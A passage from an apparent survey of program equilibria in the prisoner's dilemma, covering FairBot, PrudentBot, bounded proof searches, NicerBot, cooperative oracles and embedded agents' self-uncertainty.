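| **FairBot** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
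| **Oracle agent** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the oracle agent against all five opponents, and better against the two that cooperate conditionally.

### Limited proof searches

No one could run the original FairBot, because no algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch therefore studied FairBot_k, which checks only proofs of up to k symbols. The original argument does not automatically apply to FairBot_k, because the proof that Löb's theorem provides might be longer than k symbols.

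Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ mean "has a proof of at most n symbols". Suppose the proof system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, and proofs do not grow too much when the system encodes them as numbers. Then the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with itself", the first condition holds by FairBot's definition, so FairBot_k cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each allows for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

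Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. Levine lists this as an open problem, and notes that someone must first show that the chosen proof system meets a technical condition required by Critch's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that FairBot_k cooperates with itself for large k in one fully specified system, and checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that another program's search fails. The unlimited version can do this in PA+1, but a limited version can only search longer proofs. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question about whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length up to n. Until someone answers it, the outcomes of some matches, including some with FairBot_k, remain unknown.

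Even a generous limit on the proof search may not help against a large neural network because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network's output. Some researchers have replaced the proof search with a language model that reads the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this approach in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program as a best response to the other's. Their method solved several coordination games and a foraging task in a grid world. But a language model can misread a program, so a FairBot that relied on a language model would lose its guarantee against exploitation.

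### No program is best against every opponent

For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program can do best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues show that restricting the competition to modal agents does not solve this problem, because if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

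Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. Opponents are more likely to ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or to respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. They consider PrudentBot good enough for such a population, but they have no formal definition of "good enough".

### Whether cooperative programs recognise one another

Programs that cooperate with their own kind might still defect against other cooperative designs, as CliqueBot does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) tested this for FairBot, PrudentBot and two other programs. The first of those two cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The second, ε-grounded FairBot, doesn't use proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.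 The chance of stopping at each step prevents two such programs from running each other forever.

Oesterheld proved that any two of the four agents cooperate with each other. For example, suppose FairBot plays ε-grounded FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot certainly does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so ε-grounded FairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both agents cooperate.

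PrudentBot had to be changed slightly so that it accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, since ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. For the pairs to be program equilibria, ε must also be small enough that defecting against ε-grounded FairBot is no better than cooperating. With the payoffs used here, a defector gets 1/3 + (2/3)ε, so ε can be at most 1/2.

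These results cover four specific designs. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers still have no formal definition of the robustness they want, only an intuition that trivial differences between programs should not prevent cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations with a wider mix of eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. They assumed that FairBot_k fails to find the proofs whose length is still in question. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot_k sometimes took over, but more often it survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

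## Oracle agents with other decision rules

Fallenstein and colleagues' agent uses its oracle to find a best response, but a program can use the same predictions in other ways. For example, it could cooperate with exactly the same probability as its opponent, by using the oracle to estimate that probability closely and then flipping a coin with that bias.

### Matching the opponent's probability

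Suppose two programs follow this rule, and let x and y be their probabilities of cooperating. The rule requires only that x = y, so every shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and the oracle's predictions would be correct at any of them. FairBot also returns cooperation for cooperation, but Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

Both players prefer x to be as high as possible, since each expects a payoff of (2/3)x + (1/3)(1 − x), or 1/3 + x/3. But the rule does not single out x = 1.

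Jessica Taylor, one of Fallenstein's co-authors, proposed a small change that does select it. Her program, NicerBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. For two NicerBots, this gives:

- x = ε + (1 − ε)y
- y = ε + (1 − ε)x

The equations are easier to solve in terms of the probabilities of defecting, 1 − x and 1 − y. They become 1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x), which together give 1 − x = (1 − ε)²(1 − x). Since (1 − ε)² is less than 1, the only solution is x = y = 1, so both programs cooperate with certainty, however small ε is. The result is the same when a NicerBot plays against a plain matching program.

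However, if the oracle's estimates can be wrong by up to δ, then by the same calculation each NicerBot could defect with a probability of almost δ/ε, so δ must be much smaller than ε.

Against a constant defector, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε. It gets 0 when it cooperates and 1/3 when it defects, so its expected payoff is (1 − ε)/3, which is ε/3 less than it would get by always defecting. If ε is 1%, the difference is 1/300. NicerBot loses the same amount against the best-responding oracle agent, which always defects in this game.

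Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot is NicerBot with simulation in place of the oracle. A single run of the opponent is enough, because copying its result reproduces the opponent's probability of cooperating. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations averages 1/ε levels, or 100 if ε is 1%. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors, but the chain gets longer. Oesterheld obtained the program from a general method for turning repeated-game strategies into programs. The program corresponds to tit-for-tat, with the simulated action taking the place of the opponent's last move.

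A similar nudge works in other games. A program can use the oracle to find both players' probabilities and check whether some small shift by both would benefit both. If so, it makes its part of the shift with probability ε. An outcome therefore cannot be a fixed point if it leaves such a gain available.

In its simplest form, this program cooperates with a constant defector, because mutual cooperation would always be better for both. It therefore needs another condition, which makes it defect if it would otherwise get less than it could secure alone. Raising this minimum is risky, because if two such programs each require more than 2/3, no outcome gives both that much, and they defect.

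### Choosing the best fixed point

Another approach keeps the matching rule but restricts the choice of oracle. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes using a reflective oracle that leads to a Pareto-optimal fixed point, meaning that no other fixed point would make one player better off without making another worse off. With such an oracle, two matching programs cooperate with certainty.

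A cooperative oracle can select among fixed points, but it must report accurately what each program does, and it cannot make a program depart from its code. Two best-responding agents therefore still defect, because mutual defection is their only fixed point. The oracle does help them in the game where both win if their actions match, because it rules out the fixed point in which both choose at random and win only half the time.

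The definition of Pareto optimality has to specify whose interests count. Suppose a jailer wants the two prisoners to serve as long as possible but has no influence on the game. If the jailer's interests count, every outcome is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps one prisoner without harming the other harms the jailer. The problem is general, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

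Garrabrant's solution is to ignore third parties on whom the players do not depend. Garrabrant later named a researcher who writes as Diffractor as the person continuing this work. In Diffractor's version, from 2018, one player depends on another if its strategy or utility function queries the oracle about the other, either directly or through a chain of players. Switching to a different oracle counts as an improvement for a player if three conditions hold:

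- The player gains.
- Nobody the player depends on loses.
- Payoffs stay the same for everyone who does not depend on the player.

The jailer depends on the prisoners but not vice versa, so the jailer's loss does not prevent an improvement for the prisoners. Everyone uses the same oracle, so without the third condition, a better outcome in one game could come at the expense of players in an unrelated game.

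Diffractor stated that some oracle meets this standard exactly for every self-contained game with finitely many players, and approximately for infinite chains of players. Diffractor only sketched the argument and left out the full proofs because of their length. The definition of dependence is also provisional, and Garrabrant called it "clunky". It is based on which queries a program makes, whether or not the answers affect what the program does.

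A cooperative oracle cannot make up for a poor decision rule. Like FairBot, the matching program cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. It also does badly against an opponent that cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the matching program's (or zero, if that would be negative), because the only fixed point is for both to defect.

NicerBot copes better with this opponent. If ε is 0.1, the equations give a cooperation probability of 0.91 for NicerBot and 0.90 for the opponent. NicerBot's expected payoff is 0.63 and the opponent's is 0.64, which is less than the 2/3 the opponent would have got by matching.

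Diffractor wanted a single rule, as general as "choose a best response", that would give opponents a reason to cooperate but still exploit unconditional cooperators. Diffractor found only rules for particular games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $100 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder considers an even split fair, she can reject an offer of x dollars, where x is below 50, with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). The proposer then expects exactly $50, so he gains nothing by offering less than half. This rule requires a definition of fairness, and Garrabrant described the problem of finding one as wide open.

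### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An evidential reasoner cooperates with her copy because she treats her choice as evidence about the copy's. An ordinary reflective oracle can remove that evidence. Suppose two copies learn from the oracle that each cooperates with probability x. The oracle answers each copy independently, so once they know x, one copy's action gives no further evidence about the other's. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, an evidential reasoner therefore finds that defecting is better by 1/3, just as a causal reasoner does.

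If x is 0 or 1, one of the actions has probability zero. The probability of an event given that action is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the theory does not assign the action a value.

This can lead to absurd choices even without an opponent. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain it will take the $5. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined, so the oracle can treat the $10 as worthless. The agent then takes the $5, as it expected to.

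At a workshop at Stanford in May 2015, Taylor and other participants tried to avoid the problem by considering joint distributions over the players' actions in which each player takes an action with the highest conditional expected utility, except with some small probability. An evidential equilibrium is the limit of such distributions as that probability goes to zero.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε. A player's expected payoff is 2/3 given that she cooperates and 1/3 given that she defects, so cooperating is better for every positive ε. Mutual cooperation is therefore an evidential equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because every Nash equilibrium is. The players' actions in a Nash equilibrium are independent, so conditioning on one player's action doesn't change the probabilities of the other's.

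The problem with this definition is that the result depends on which outcomes get the small probability. If it went to outcomes in which only one player defects, a player would expect a payoff of 1 from defecting, and defection would look better. A reader pointed out that the definition was equivalent to a much simpler property. The workshop notes' author agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed another, in which every outcome has positive probability and every player maximises conditional expected utility. The author then decided that the new definition also seemed wrong, and suggested adding small random mistakes to the game itself.

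A later proposal builds the small probabilities into the oracle. A conditional oracle compares the probability of a good result under each of two actions. Its answers must be limits of the answers that would be correct if every possible oracle had some positive probability. In those cases the agent sometimes takes the $10, so the value of doing so is well defined, and the oracle must recommend it. Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that a consistent solution exists.

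This proposal also makes each player's action evidence about the other's again, which it was not when the oracle answered each call independently. The oracle itself is now random, but each possible oracle gives a fixed answer to each query. Suppose the world runs a single program twice, once as each player in the prisoner's dilemma. Both runs make the same query and get the same answer, so the players' actions always match and the oracle must answer "cooperate". The F(a, a) model gave the same result earlier, but there the modeler had to put a in both places by hand.

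However, this proposal can fail when a decision has several stages. Suppose one agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and handing control to a second agent, which then chooses between 1/2 and 1. Both agents want to maximize the payoff. There is a consistent solution in which the second agent chooses 1/2, because in nearby cases the first agent is more likely to choose 0 when the second would choose 1. The first agent never chooses 0 in this solution, but the possibility still affects the outcome. The same problem arises in games where all players share a payoff.

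### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

In Meulemans and colleagues' model, agents assign positive probability to every action because they don't know exactly what kind of agent they are. Each agent has beliefs about which universe it is in, and a universe specifies everything, including the agent's own behaviour. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it is likely to take that action, and uses these reweighted beliefs to predict what its opponent will do.

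Within each universe, the players choose independently. Their actions are connected only in the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks it probably faces a copy of itself, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate, but doesn't cause it to. Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs coupled if information about the agent's own policy is also information about the rest of the universe, and decoupled otherwise.

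In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best one according to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for what happens. If an action has probability zero, the player's beliefs about its consequences must be a limit of beliefs that give every action positive probability.

Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. Meulemans and colleagues show this with an example that has the same probabilities as the workshop's, 1 − ε for mutual cooperation and ε for mutual defection. But the definition does not require cooperation. If the players' beliefs are decoupled, including their beliefs about actions they do not take, they behave as in some Nash equilibrium, so they defect.

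Meulemans and colleagues show when cooperation is guaranteed by considering two identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each round is then equivalent to a one-shot game, but the agents can learn from earlier rounds. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its opponent being a copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the opponent's policy being drawn independently from a fixed distribution over deterministic policies.

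Let p be an agent's current probability that it faces a copy. A copy will make the same choice as the agent, but the agent's choice gives no evidence about what any other opponent will do. Cooperating therefore raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by p, which adds (2/3)p to the agent's expected payoff, but the act of cooperating also lowers that payoff by 1/3. The agent cooperates if p is greater than 1/2. In the first round p equals α, so in a game played only once, α must be greater than 1/2 for the agent to cooperate.

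In later rounds a smaller α can be enough. The agents are identical, so they always take the same action, and this gradually persuades each of them that it faces a copy. Let m_k be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in each of the first k rounds against an opponent that did the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the opponent is a copy are α to (1 − α)m_k. The agents therefore start cooperating once

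α > m_k / (1 + m_k),

and they cooperate in every round after that. For example, suppose that α is 0.3, and that half of all policies would defect in the first round and 40% in both of the first two. The threshold is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one round and 2/7 after two, so the agents defect twice and then cooperate forever. But if half of all policies would *always* defect against a defector, the threshold never falls below 1/3, and the agents never cooperate.

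Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that beliefs are always coupled under the Solomonoff prior, which favours universes that short programs can generate. This theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because the coupling may be too weak to meet the threshold.

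Agents with decoupled beliefs can also cooperate if each wrongly believes that its choice *causes* the other to cooperate. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its action. Two such agents end up cooperating if α is above the same long-run threshold, m_∞/(1 + m_∞), where m_∞ is the limit of m_k.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that consider all computable universes and universes containing other agents like themselves. They prove that these agents' behaviour converges to an approximate version of their equilibrium. But when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, almost anything can be an equilibrium, because for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies optimal. The Matching Pennies players in Leike and colleagues' example,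 who never experiment, have such beliefs. The agents must also share an oracle, whose answers already agree with one another before the agents meet.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes a related agent based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. Wyeth's agent instead predicts its own actions along with its observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. It assigns every finite history a positive probability, so it can condition on any action without dividing by zero. Wyeth expects learning from its own actions to affect how the agent plays against copies of itself, and suggests using a cooperative oracle for such games, but has not yet studied them.

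This agent plans one step at a time and predicts its later actions instead of planning them, so it may not trust itself. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to swim to another island but may never jump in, because it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once it was in the water. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents which plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to the best policy, even by the standard of their own beliefs.

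Wyeth stated a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its future choices would act almost optimally in a deterministic environment. A note now marks the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Wyeth thinks cooperative oracles might make a repair possible, but doubts the theorem is true as stated.
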